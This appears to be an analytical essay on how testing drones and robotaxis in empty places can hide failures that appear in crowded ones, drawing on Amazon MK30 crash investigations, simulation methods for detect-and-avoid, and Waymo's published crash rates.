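Without rates, following one aircraft from an empty place to a crowded one helps. Amazon's MK30 is a good choice because federal investigators have examined several of its crashes. At about 83 pounds, it is also too heavy for the small-drone rules.

| Date | Place | What happened | Did it need something nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Pendleton test range, Oregon | Two drones collided | Yes |
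| December 2024 | Pendleton | Two drones shut down their propellers in the air | No |
| February 2025 | Pendleton | A drone hit a cart while avoiding another drone | Yes |
| October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit a crane | Yes |
| November 2025 | Waco, Texas | A drone hit a cable | Yes |
| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | A drone hit an apartment building | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone hit a cable, then a garage | Yes |

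That makes five drones at the test range and five in customer service. The MK30 has flown far more often in service, so a crude comparison of crashes per flight would make the empty range look much more dangerous than the suburbs. But Amazon says it designs its Pendleton trials to push the aircraft to its limits, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The September 2024 collision, for example, happened during a test of flight with a failed engine.

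A sparse setting readily reveals crashes like those of December 2024. The drones' software wrongly registered that they had landed. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs that pressed in on landing, and its software shut down only if two of three sensors (the two prongs and the lidar) agreed. A faulty lidar reading alone could not have met that rule. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to do the prongs' job.

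Published accounts disagree about whether rain was involved. According to NTSB documents cited in a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The official probable cause, in the copy at RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of weather. A weather station can miss a light shower, so both accounts may be right. If the air was dry, the update alone was enough to cause the fault, which would also have appeared at a dry test site.

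The second drone fell four minutes after the first, running the same software in the same conditions, so the two crashes amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Both drones came down on a test range instead of a street, which supports the use of test ranges.

Amazon did not find at Pendleton that dust could upset the sensors that measure altitude. It discovered the problem after flying in the desert around Phoenix. The company stopped deliveries in January 2025, the FAA approved its changes on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Dust is unrelated to density as defined here, but the problem was hidden in the same way, because a failure that requires dust will not appear where there is little of it.

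The February 2025 test, held during the pause, was more relevant to suburbs than its rural setting suggests. The testers wanted to see how the MK30 handled problems while climbing away after a delivery. They had a cart below it and another drone flying above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as designed, but hit the cart. It settled on the ground beside the cart, then took off again without a command, began to oscillate, and crashed. The NTSB gave the cause as failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

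The MK30 detected the drone above it and moved out of the way, but failed because a second object was in its new path. The testers produced this double encounter in a morning, while an operator flying over ranchland might wait decades for one.

### The crane in Tolleson

Amazon's ground crews in Tolleson scanned the surroundings from a rooftop each morning and again around midday. On 1 October 2025 they scanned at about 6:58 and saw no obstacles. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the board's records. It stood a mile and a quarter from the drones' base, and the midday scan came too late to prevent a crash.

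Two scans a day would be plenty over a ranch, where the skyline might change once a year. In a growing city, a crane put up just after the morning scan can stand for about five hours before the next one.

The second defence was the drone's own obstacle avoidance. FLYING reports that an MK30 should switch to vertical flight and look for a landing spot when it meets an unexpected obstacle. Neither drone did so in time, despite daylight, calm air and ten miles of visibility. The crane could not avoid the drones, so in the gas model the chance that an encounter became a collision depended only on the drones' chance of failing to avoid the crane.

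The reported heights are not quite consistent. Amazon had planned the flight at about 200 feet above the ground, and the first drone's last recorded height, about 150 feet before it reached the crane, was also about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the tip of the crane was at 197 feet and the impacts were at 150 to 165 feet. Perhaps the operator's estimates were off, the drone descended in its last second or two, or it was already flying lower than it had calculated. A 40-foot height error would go unnoticed over a ranch. The NTSB's factual report gives no probable cause, so it is unclear whether a height error contributed to the crash.

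The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a group for private pilots, argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes indicated "a systemic problem". That inference about the cause is reasonable, and it means the two crashes should count as little more than one when estimating a crash rate. The second crash also happened only because a steady stream of deliveries had put more than one drone in the air, which might not be the case on a test range.

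Testers at Pendleton could have learned how the MK30 responds to a crane by putting one on its route. They would have had more trouble discovering that the rooftop scans were too infrequent, because operators on a closed range usually arrange for any crane themselves and so already know it is there.

Gizmodo's *Amazon Delivery Drones Crash Into a Crane in Arizona, Feds Investigating* reports that Amazon added visual inspections to look for cranes after the crash. These inspections make a drone less likely to encounter a crane that Amazon doesn't know about, but they don't necessarily make the drone better at avoiding one.

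### Cables in Waco and Huntington Woods

On 18 November 2025, less than three weeks after Amazon began deliveries in Waco, one of its MK30 drones dropped off a parcel in a customer's backyard and hit what Amazon called "a thin, overhead internet cable" on the way up (Fox Business, *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*). The drone damaged its propellers but landed under control. Amazon reported the strike to the FAA and paid for the cable. The NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. The public learned of the strike after CNBC obtained a video.

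A year and two days later, another MK30 had a similar accident in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. After delivering a bottle of shampoo, it hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and, according to the customer, lost a propeller. This time the drone did not land safely. Gil (2026), in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*, reports that it tried to climb, crashed onto the neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. The FAA is investigating. Gil reported on 25 November that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, although Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both agencies as investigating.

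The MK30 drops its parcels from about 13 feet, so in a yard with overhead wires it may have to pass the wires twice on every delivery. Both drones descended safely and hit the cable while climbing. Investigators have not explained why. The drone may monitor the ground below it more closely than the air above, or it may have drifted sideways while hovering.

The February test at Pendleton covered this same part of the flight, nine months before Waco. The testers added a cart and another drone as obstacles. If another test included a cable strung across the yard, either the MK30 passed, or it failed and the problem was not fixed. Staged tests cover only the obstacles that testers think of, so they can miss others that drones meet in suburbs.

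Two strikes a year apart are also evidence about how well Amazon learns from its incidents. Amazon had evidently not eliminated cable strikes a year after Waco, but it may have made them much rarer per flight, since the fleet was flying far more by then.

### An apartment building in Richardson

The February 2026 crash, in which nobody was hurt, is the hardest to classify. Daleo's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* reports that an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, a Dallas suburb, while a resident was filming the drone because she had never seen one in action. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* reports that Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight at the time and the building suffered minimal damage.

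No official cause has been published. If the drone failed to detect the wall, the failure was density-dependent, and testing on an empty range would have hidden it. If a motor or the positioning system failed and the wall was merely in the way, the same fault would have caused a crash at Pendleton too, and testers would have found it. The second explanation is perhaps likelier because a large building is much easier to see than a cable, but that is a guess.

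### Too few cables or too few flights

Amazon tested in an empty area, but its test programme was also small, and a small programme misses rare failures wherever it takes place. The suburban crashes therefore cannot be attributed to the empty test site alone.

The MK30 had made about 6,300 flights before the FAA approved it. Amazon now says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, so the fleet matches that total in little more than a day. By the rule of three, 6,300 flights without a cable strike would rule out only rates above one in 2,100 flights, which is nearly three strikes a day at today's volume. The real rate is evidently far lower.

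Amazon also says it delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 up to late November. If that means at least 200,000, the two publicised crashes that year amount to at most one per 100,000 deliveries. At one crash per 100,000 flights, Amazon would have had about a 6% chance of seeing even one crash if it had made all 6,300 test flights in a perfect copy of a suburb, including every cable and apartment building. The true rate may be higher, because Amazon may have been lucky and some crashes may not have been publicised, but even at three times that rate the chance would be only 17%.

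Ordinary flying in a realistic place would therefore probably have missed these failures too. For a 95% chance of seeing one at the lower rate, Amazon would have needed about 300,000 flights, or 50 days of its present service. Staging encounters deliberately is much quicker. If a drone hits one in ten cables strung across its path, testers have a 95% chance of seeing a collision within 29 attempts.

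None of this applies to a range without cables, where even a million flights would reveal nothing about them.

### Delivery drones with better records

Amazon's competitors Zipline and Wing had completed more than 2 million deliveries between them by late 2025, according to FLYING. If none of those deliveries killed a bystander, the rule of three would put the risk below 1.5 deaths per million deliveries, which could be used to argue that the danger of crowded places is overstated.

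That would be reassuring for a small service but much less so for a large one. Amazon aims to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by 2030, and a rate of 1.5 deaths per million packages would mean 750 deaths a year. The total also covers the whole world and does not separate suburbs from open country. To use it as evidence against the hypothesis, one would need each company's crashes, sorted by cause and by how built-up the area was.

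Amazon's record is a partial counterexample. Its MK30 drone has made hundreds of thousands of suburban deliveries in a year, with two publicised crashes and no reported injuries in either. A drone with serious undiscovered weaknesses in ordinary suburban flying would surely have done worse. FLYING noted in late 2025 that Amazon had given no delivery total since passing 100 in 2023, so until recently nobody outside the company could estimate the drone's crash rate.

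The record is good partly because most backyards have nothing in the drone's way, and Amazon can increase the share of clear yards it serves by choosing where to fly. It has since put the home where the MK30 hit the cable on a no-drone list, which prevents another collision there even if the drone is no better at detecting cables. But Amazon planned to serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026, and it can't list every yard with a wire in it unless it first finds the wires.

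## Simulation and staged encounters

Engineers can test how a drone responds to other aircraft without waiting for chance encounters, either by simulating thousands of encounters or by sending a second aircraft to meet the drone. With either method, they can measure how often the drone fails per encounter, which they can't learn from a record of flights in nearly empty airspace.

### Building encounters from recorded traffic

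An encounter model is a set of probability tables from which a computer draws pairs of flight paths. One of the most widely accepted models, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, is a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for one variable, such as speed, depend on the values of others, such as altitude. *A Drone Encounter Model for Detect and Avoid Evaluation in U-space*, by Pastor, Del Hierro and Barrado, describes this model and a newer European one based on radar data from 2015 to 2018. Neither model includes flight plans, because an encounter lasts only one or two minutes and the aircraft's destinations hardly affect it.

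Drones hover and follow programmed routes, so Pastor and colleagues built a separate model for them that constructs each encounter outwards from the moment of closest approach. The model samples how near two drones will pass, at what angle and how fast. It adds stretches of flight before and after that moment, such as a climb, a turn or a hover, then shifts and rotates one path so that the encounter matches the sampled values. This method spends little computing time on drones that never come near each other.

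In one simulated encounter, a drone hovered for about a minute while another approached almost at right angles. The first drone then accelerated out of its hover so suddenly that none of the three alert levels being tested gave protection. Pastor and colleagues say that some published designs seem to have ignored encounters with acceleration.

The model's tables contain expert estimates because there was too little data on real drone flights to fill them. The model can therefore show that leaving a hover is dangerous, but not how often a drone will do so in front of another drone.

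### The risk ratio

To measure avoidance, engineers run the same encounters with and without it:

risk ratio = near misses with avoidance ÷ near misses without avoidance

A risk ratio of 1 means that avoidance achieves nothing, and a ratio above 1 means that it causes more near misses than it prevents. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024, updated October 2025) calculates the ratio for pilots who rely on their eyes. In 100 simulated encounters, 32 ended in near misses when nobody took avoiding action, so running each encounter ten times would give 320. When two Cessna pilots looked out for each other and each waited 12 seconds after a sighting before turning at the standard rate, the risk ratio was 0.584, which corresponds to 187 near misses instead of 320.

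ASSURE attributes its main table of ratios to a set of 10,000 encounters, but the near-miss ratios match fractions with a denominator of 320, so they probably come from a smaller set. If so, they are based on only 32 distinct near misses, and small differences between the ratios mean little.

When only one of the Cessna pilots took avoiding action, the ratio was 0.775. If two pilots failed independently, as the gas model assumes, their joint ratio would be 0.775 squared, or 0.60, which is close to the simulated 0.584.

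An ASTM International standard sets a target of 0.3 for detect and avoid on drones. Pilots usually can't see a small drone, so the drone has to match the combined performance of two pilots avoiding each other. ASSURE supports the target because its simulated Cessna pilots reached about 0.3 when they reacted within six seconds and either turned three times as sharply or kept a better lookout. The target is demanding compared with the 12-second case.

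The risk ratio is useful when a drone moves to a new place because it doesn't depend on how often encounters happen, so a low ratio doesn't mean that a busy place is safe. In the earlier gas-model example, a drone with no avoidance had 2 passes within 500 feet per 1,000 hours over the ranch and 44 over the suburb. A ratio of 0.3 would cut the suburban figure to 13, still about six times the ranch figure without avoidance.

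The ratio also changes if the new place has different kinds of encounters. When only one simulated Cessna pilot acted to avoid the other aircraft, with the same 12-second delay, the ratio was 0.775 against another Cessna and 0.931 against a drone.

### Putting two aircraft on converging paths

ASSURE based its simulated pilots on real flights. From July 2023 to August 2024, 78 pilots, mostly students at Delta State University in Mississippi, flew set routes while another aircraft followed a route planned to meet theirs. They wore eye-tracking glasses and called out any traffic they saw, but did not learn the purpose of the test until afterward. The aircraft stayed about 500 feet apart vertically, and a safety pilot with a traffic display watched for trouble.

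| Other aircraft | How they met | Encounters | Pilot saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aeroplane | Overtaking | 60 | 55 (92%) |
| Helicopter | Overtaking | 33 | 15 (45%) |
| Helicopter | Head-on | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Helicopter | Crossing from the left | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Helicopter | Crossing from the right | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| Drone | Overtaking | 50 | 22 (44%) |

ASSURE gives an overall detection rate of 43%, but these counts add up to 110 sightings in 189 encounters, or 58%. The differences between rows matter more than the overall figure. The pilots sat on the left, so the nose and instrument panel blocked much of their view to the right. They first saw the aeroplane at an average distance of 1.35 nautical miles and the drone at 0.34.

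To turn these sightings into a simulation, ASSURE used an equation from earlier research:

chance of seeing the other aircraft = 1 − *e*^(−*βQ*)

*Q* is the sum, second by second, of how large the other aircraft looks to the pilot, adjusted for haze. *β* measures how attentively pilots look out. ASSURE estimated it from these flights and those of an earlier project.

The drone flights provide a rough check on the equation. A 92% chance of seeing the aeroplane means *βQ* is about 2.5. ASSURE takes the drone to have 36% of a Cessna's visible area, and pilots closed on it at 60 knots instead of 43, which left less time to look. Adjusting for both gives *βQ* of about 0.64 and a 47% chance of seeing the drone, close to the 44% observed. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two sets of flights differed in other ways. The drone had an 18-foot wingspan, so pilots would presumably see most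 small drones less often.

The flights tested whether pilots saw each other but not whether they got out of the way, because the aircraft were already separated in height. The simulation therefore had to assume how long pilots would wait before turning and how sharply they would turn.

The flights also took place over quiet countryside. Some pilots said the lack of other traffic made the helicopter stand out, while others said radio traffic made it harder to spot. A staged encounter in an empty area adds the second aircraft, but not the radio calls and other traffic that would divide a pilot's attention in busy airspace. However, about half the pilots said they had looked out for traffic more than usual, and they were no more likely than the rest to see the other aircraft.

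### Drawing rare cases more often

Some encounters are so rare that even a simulator seldom produces them. Suppose a drone can avoid any single aircraft but fails half the time when a second one appears. If encounters occur every 10 hours and last a minute, about one in 600 involves a second aircraft, so the drone fails in about one in 1,200. Engineers who simulated 1,200 ordinary encounters would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

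Importance sampling includes rare cases more often than they naturally occur, then corrects for the difference. If the engineers put a second aircraft in half of the 1,200 encounters, 300 times its natural share, the drone fails about 300 times. They count each failure as 1/300 of a failure, which gives an estimate of one failure in 1,200 encounters. This estimate would usually be within 10% of the true rate.

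Testers can use the same runs to predict failures in a busier place. Where encounters come every hour, a second aircraft appears in about one encounter in 60. Each simulated failure then counts as 1/30 of a failure, and the estimated chance of failure rises to one in 120 encounters. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) warn in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* that without this correction, testing that favours some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions. The correction depends on knowing how common each case is in real traffic, and it can't help with a case the simulator never produces.

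Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues, in *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility*, used a related method for drones and air taxis south of Paris. When two aircraft came within 100 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically, the program saved the state of the whole simulation, then continued copies of it, each with new random variations. Repeating this at shorter distances produced enough collisions to count. In one test, about one flight in 100 came within the outer limits, and one in 10,000 ended in a collision.

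For air taxis flying between two suburbs, detect-and-avoid software cut close approaches (within 50 metres horizontally and 15 metres vertically) from 6.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 flights, a risk ratio of 0.22. All the remaining close approaches happened over the suburbs where the taxis took off and landed. The software did not work during vertical flight, and an arriving taxi could meet a climbing one with no time to react. The whole-route ratio therefore hides how poor the protection was at the busy ends of the route.

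Stroeve and colleagues caution that the numbers depend on their assumptions and on many model settings. For example, they left out advance planning to keep flights apart, and such planning would probably have prevented many of the close approaches.

### Searching for failures

Another approach is to search for failures directly, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) did in *Adaptive Stress Testing* with prototypes of ACAS X. The FAA was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the existing collision-avoidance system for airliners. TCAS had worked very well, but engineers expected its nuisance alerts to rise dramatically as traffic became denser, a problem that lighter traffic had kept small.

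In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the chance events in a simulator to try to cause a near miss. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains the scoring for ACAS X. A run without a near miss receives an infinite penalty. Otherwise, the score is the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability, so the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near miss scores highest. Three one-in-ten events in a row would score better than a single one-in-10,000 event. The program only chooses the starting values for the simulator's random numbers, so it can run without information about how ACAS X works.

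The search favours likely events because it could almost always find an unlikely failure, such as an oncoming car swerving into one's lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues searched encounters involving two or three aircraft, and looked for cases in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. They passed the results to the ACAS X developers.

The total risk of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely route to it. A system with 1,000 separate one-in-a-million routes to a collision is about as dangerous as a system with a single one-in-a-thousand route, but its most likely route is 1,000 times less likely. Engineers can use the search to find latent failure modes, but they need something like importance sampling to estimate how often those failures will happen.

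Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) extended the method to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their program steers several vessels at once to try to cause a collision with a ship that has avoidance software. It stores earlier observations because it has access to only part of the simulator's state, and its scoring discourages abrupt turns that real ships would be unlikely to make. The trained program worked across different kinds of encounter, and the researchers could also adapt it to another version of the avoidance software.

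In 2023, Feng and colleagues developed a "dense" learning method for testing self-driving cars. Most moments of ordinary driving carry no risk of a crash, so they provide little information for training a program to create dangerous traffic. The method removes those moments from training and keeps the critical ones. "Dense" refers to the information in the training data, not to the traffic. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites a 2025 successor by Feng that uses dense learning to generate test environments for connected and automated vehicles.

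Programs that search for dangerous situations can also make a test unfair. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that making a test steadily harder reduces the number of safe responses until none remains. A crash when no safe response is left would not show whether the car drives well.

### What a simulator leaves out

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) agree that quiet settings can mislead, because a car can accumulate miles on empty roads where no other driver challenges it. But they argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. They were proposing formal driving rules as an alternative to relying on tests, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of testing.

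A simulator that is accurate for one version of a car's software may not be accurate for the next. Suppose engineers show that their simulator predicts a car's accident rate to within one in a billion per hour, then change the software. Once in 100 million hours, the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If nobody modelled that confusion, the simulator will miss a risk ten times as large as its supposed error. ASSURE's simulation could have a similar problem if pilots reacted to a drone's strange manoeuvre with something other than a steady turn.

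Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that near misses predict the rarest accidents, though the near misses they discuss are disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over to prevent an accident. Suppose a drone has 1,000 near misses, 990 because it turned late and 10 because it didn't detect the other aircraft at all. If collisions happen only when the drone doesn't detect the other aircraft, halving the number of late turns would cut near misses to 505 without preventing any collisions.

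*A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* is meant to make near misses more informative for small drones. It assumes an upper limit on the probability that a near miss is a collision, then looks for the smallest near-miss distances that stay within that limit. But the calculation assumes that no drone takes avoiding action, which can change the ratio of near misses to collisions, as the late turns show. Engineers should therefore count each kind of near miss separately.

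Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, partly answer the doubts about simulators. They propose running similar scenarios on the road and in the simulator, then testing whether the failure rates agree. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but get only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, and confidence reaches 95% only after the engineers improve the simulator.

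This works for fairly common events, but not for one-in-100-million failures. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a small road sample will usually contain no very rare failures, so a simulator that also misses them can pass. The two failure rates can also match when the underlying failures differ. For rare failures, engineers would also need evidence that the simulator's physics and software are sound. Zhao and colleagues leave the mathematics of combining that evidence with test results to future work.

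They also show that deliberately chosen scenarios don't always reveal faults faster than ordinary operation. Suppose there are two possible faults and testers can run 1,000 tests. With chosen scenarios, they run 50 tests of each of 20 types.

| Where the fault lies | Chance of finding it in 1,000 ordinary flights | Chance of finding it with chosen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cranes, present on 1 flight in 10,000; the drone fails 1 time in 10 | 1% | 99.5% |
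| A type of landing used on half of all flights; the drone fails 1 time in 500 | 63% | 10% |

Chosen scenarios are much better at finding the crane fault but much worse at finding the landing fault, which would cause 100 times as many failures in service. An operator who had flown for years over empty land would probably have found the landing fault already, so staged tests are most useful for encounters missing from the operator's record.

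### Combining tests with flight records

To predict near misses in a new place, an operator can multiply three numbers:

near misses per hour = encounters per hour × share that would become near misses without avoidance × risk ratio

Simulations and staged flights can provide the risk ratio, and the encounter model provides the share. The number of encounters per hour has to come from records of real traffic, but the operator's own flights can help check it, even in a quiet place. If a traffic model predicts 10 encounters in 3,000 hours and the drone meets only 3 aircraft, the model is probably wrong, because 3 or fewer encounters would occur only about 1% of the time if it were right.

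Flight records can also reveal hazards that nobody thought to simulate. A single cable strike, like the MK30's in Waco, shows that the drone can miss a cable, but not which kinds of cable it misses. Engineers can find out by stringing a similar cable across a test yard and varying its thickness, height and lighting.

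## Robotaxi data

Driverless taxis meet other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on almost every trip, so their operators can measure how often the cars fail in traffic. A company that flies drones over empty land might never learn how often its drones would fail in busier airspace.

### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how many miles of test-driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

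*The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) reproduces RAND's other results. To show that they match human drivers, cars would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Showing that they were 20% better than humans would take 161 million miles for injuries and 11 billion for deaths. According to Automotive Fleet, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

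The 11-billion-mile figure is so large because a 20% improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. If the cars prevented 80% of deaths, a similar test would need only about 580 million miles.

### What the largest operator has published

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's first figure. Other American operators don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

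Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. These are the rates for crashes that injured anyone:

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
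| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were thus in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles, when its fleet was smaller, so the reduction over the next 100 million miles must have been similar.

In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so they read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

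About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury, but that can't explain most of the difference. Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for those driving recent models.

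### Which crashes remain

Waymo also breaks down its injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
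| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly all the remaining crashes are density-dependent, since only two involved a single vehicle. Rear-end crashes are now about half of the total because they fell by less than the rest. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo and two in which a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle.

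Waymo can greatly reduce its cars' chance of failing to avoid a collision, but a car waiting at a red light can do little about a distracted driver behind it. However good Waymo's software becomes, the frequency of such crashes will depend heavily on traffic and on how other people drive.

### Quiet streets and busy streets

A robotaxi that drives mostly downtown faces more danger than the average car in its county, so comparing it with the county's average driver would be unfair. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, corrected for this. All of them worked for Waymo, but they used public data on human crashes and mileage. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by how much Waymo drove there:

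adjusted human rate = sum over cells of (Waymo's miles × human crashes per mile) ÷ Waymo's total miles

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in a quiet district and 10 in a busy one, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their average is 7. If a robotaxi does 80% of its driving in the busy district, it should be compared with a human rate of 8.8. If it drives only in the quiet district, it should be compared with a rate of 4, and using 7 would make it look much safer than it is.

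Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, in the southwest of the city, where human drivers crash less often than the city average. It later moved into the busier northeast. By June 2024, adjusting for where Waymo's cars drove raised the human rate for San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles. Around Phoenix, the adjustment made almost no difference for Waymo's older cars, which drove only in the suburb of Chandler, but raised the human rate by 14% for newer cars that also drove downtown.

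The early San Francisco record would have shown little even with a fair comparison, because a human driver at the county's average rate would have had only 0.6 crashes in 100,000 miles.

Busier streets can have more injury crashes without having more serious ones. In Los Angeles, the adjustment raised the human rate for injury crashes by 34% but left the rate for serious injuries unchanged, perhaps because heavy traffic moves more slowly.

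Crash rates also vary with the time of day. In San Francisco in 2016, people drove about five times as many miles in each hour of the morning rush as between 3 and 6 a.m. Yet police-reported crashes per mile were twice as common in the early hours, and crashes that set off an airbag were more than three times as common. Drunk, tired and speeding drivers are a likely explanation. A robotaxi shares the road with these drivers, so a quiet street at 4 a.m. is not necessarily a safe place to test it.

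### From one city to another

By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. In Phoenix, Waymo's injury crash rate is 71% lower than that of human drivers. Someone who assumed the same percentage reduction in San Francisco would have predicted 1.94 injury crashes per million miles, almost three times Waymo's actual rate there. Assuming that Waymo's Phoenix crash rate would stay the same would have been much more accurate in San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, both methods would have predicted too few crashes.

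This is evidence against a strong version of the worry that quiet places hide failures. If Waymo's cars had many serious weaknesses that driving in Phoenix didn't expose, their injury rate should have risen sharply in San Francisco. But the comparison is imperfect, because Waymo kept changing its software and cars, and it entered San Francisco through the Sunset District.

Waymo's advantage in each city also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Teoh and colleagues compared it with drivers across the whole urban area around each city, without adjusting for where Waymo drove within it. They found almost the same human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco (1.27 per million miles) as in Phoenix (1.33). By their figures, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than humans in San Francisco and 81% fewer in Phoenix, whereas in Waymo's data the reduction was larger in San Francisco.

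Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times theirs. Its allowance for unreported injury crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and its adjustment for where the cars drive within the city accounts for roughly another 1.4. Most of the remaining factor of about 2.6 probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers in the dense city instead of the wider urban area. Waymo's choice seems fairer, since its cars mostly drive in the dense city, but it shows that where analysts draw the outer boundary can affect the rate more than how carefully they weight the streets inside it.

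Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo has yet to enter, or to other companies.

### Problems that came with growth

Some failures require more than one robotaxi in the same place. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor incidents in April and May 2023 in which cars from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo's, sideswiped each other. A company with one car in a city can't have a crash between its own cars there, and the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the fleet size.

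Cruise stopped driverless operations that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. As with the delivery drone that hit a cart while avoiding another drone, two things went wrong at once. Of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 happened in 2023. Since Cruise published no usable mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars became more dangerous or drove more.

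Other failures cause no crash. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must report to the federal government, and a robotaxi illegally passing a stopped school bus wouldn't appear either if it didn't hit anyone. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore no evidence that its cars handle these situations well.

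A large fleet can also overload the people who support it. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice in unusual situations. If each of 1,000 cars needed one minute of help every ten hours, two staff could handle the average load. But if a power cut turned off the traffic lights and every car asked for that minute of help within five minutes, the company would need 200 staff. A trial with ten cars would need only two staff even in the power cut, so it would not reveal the problem.

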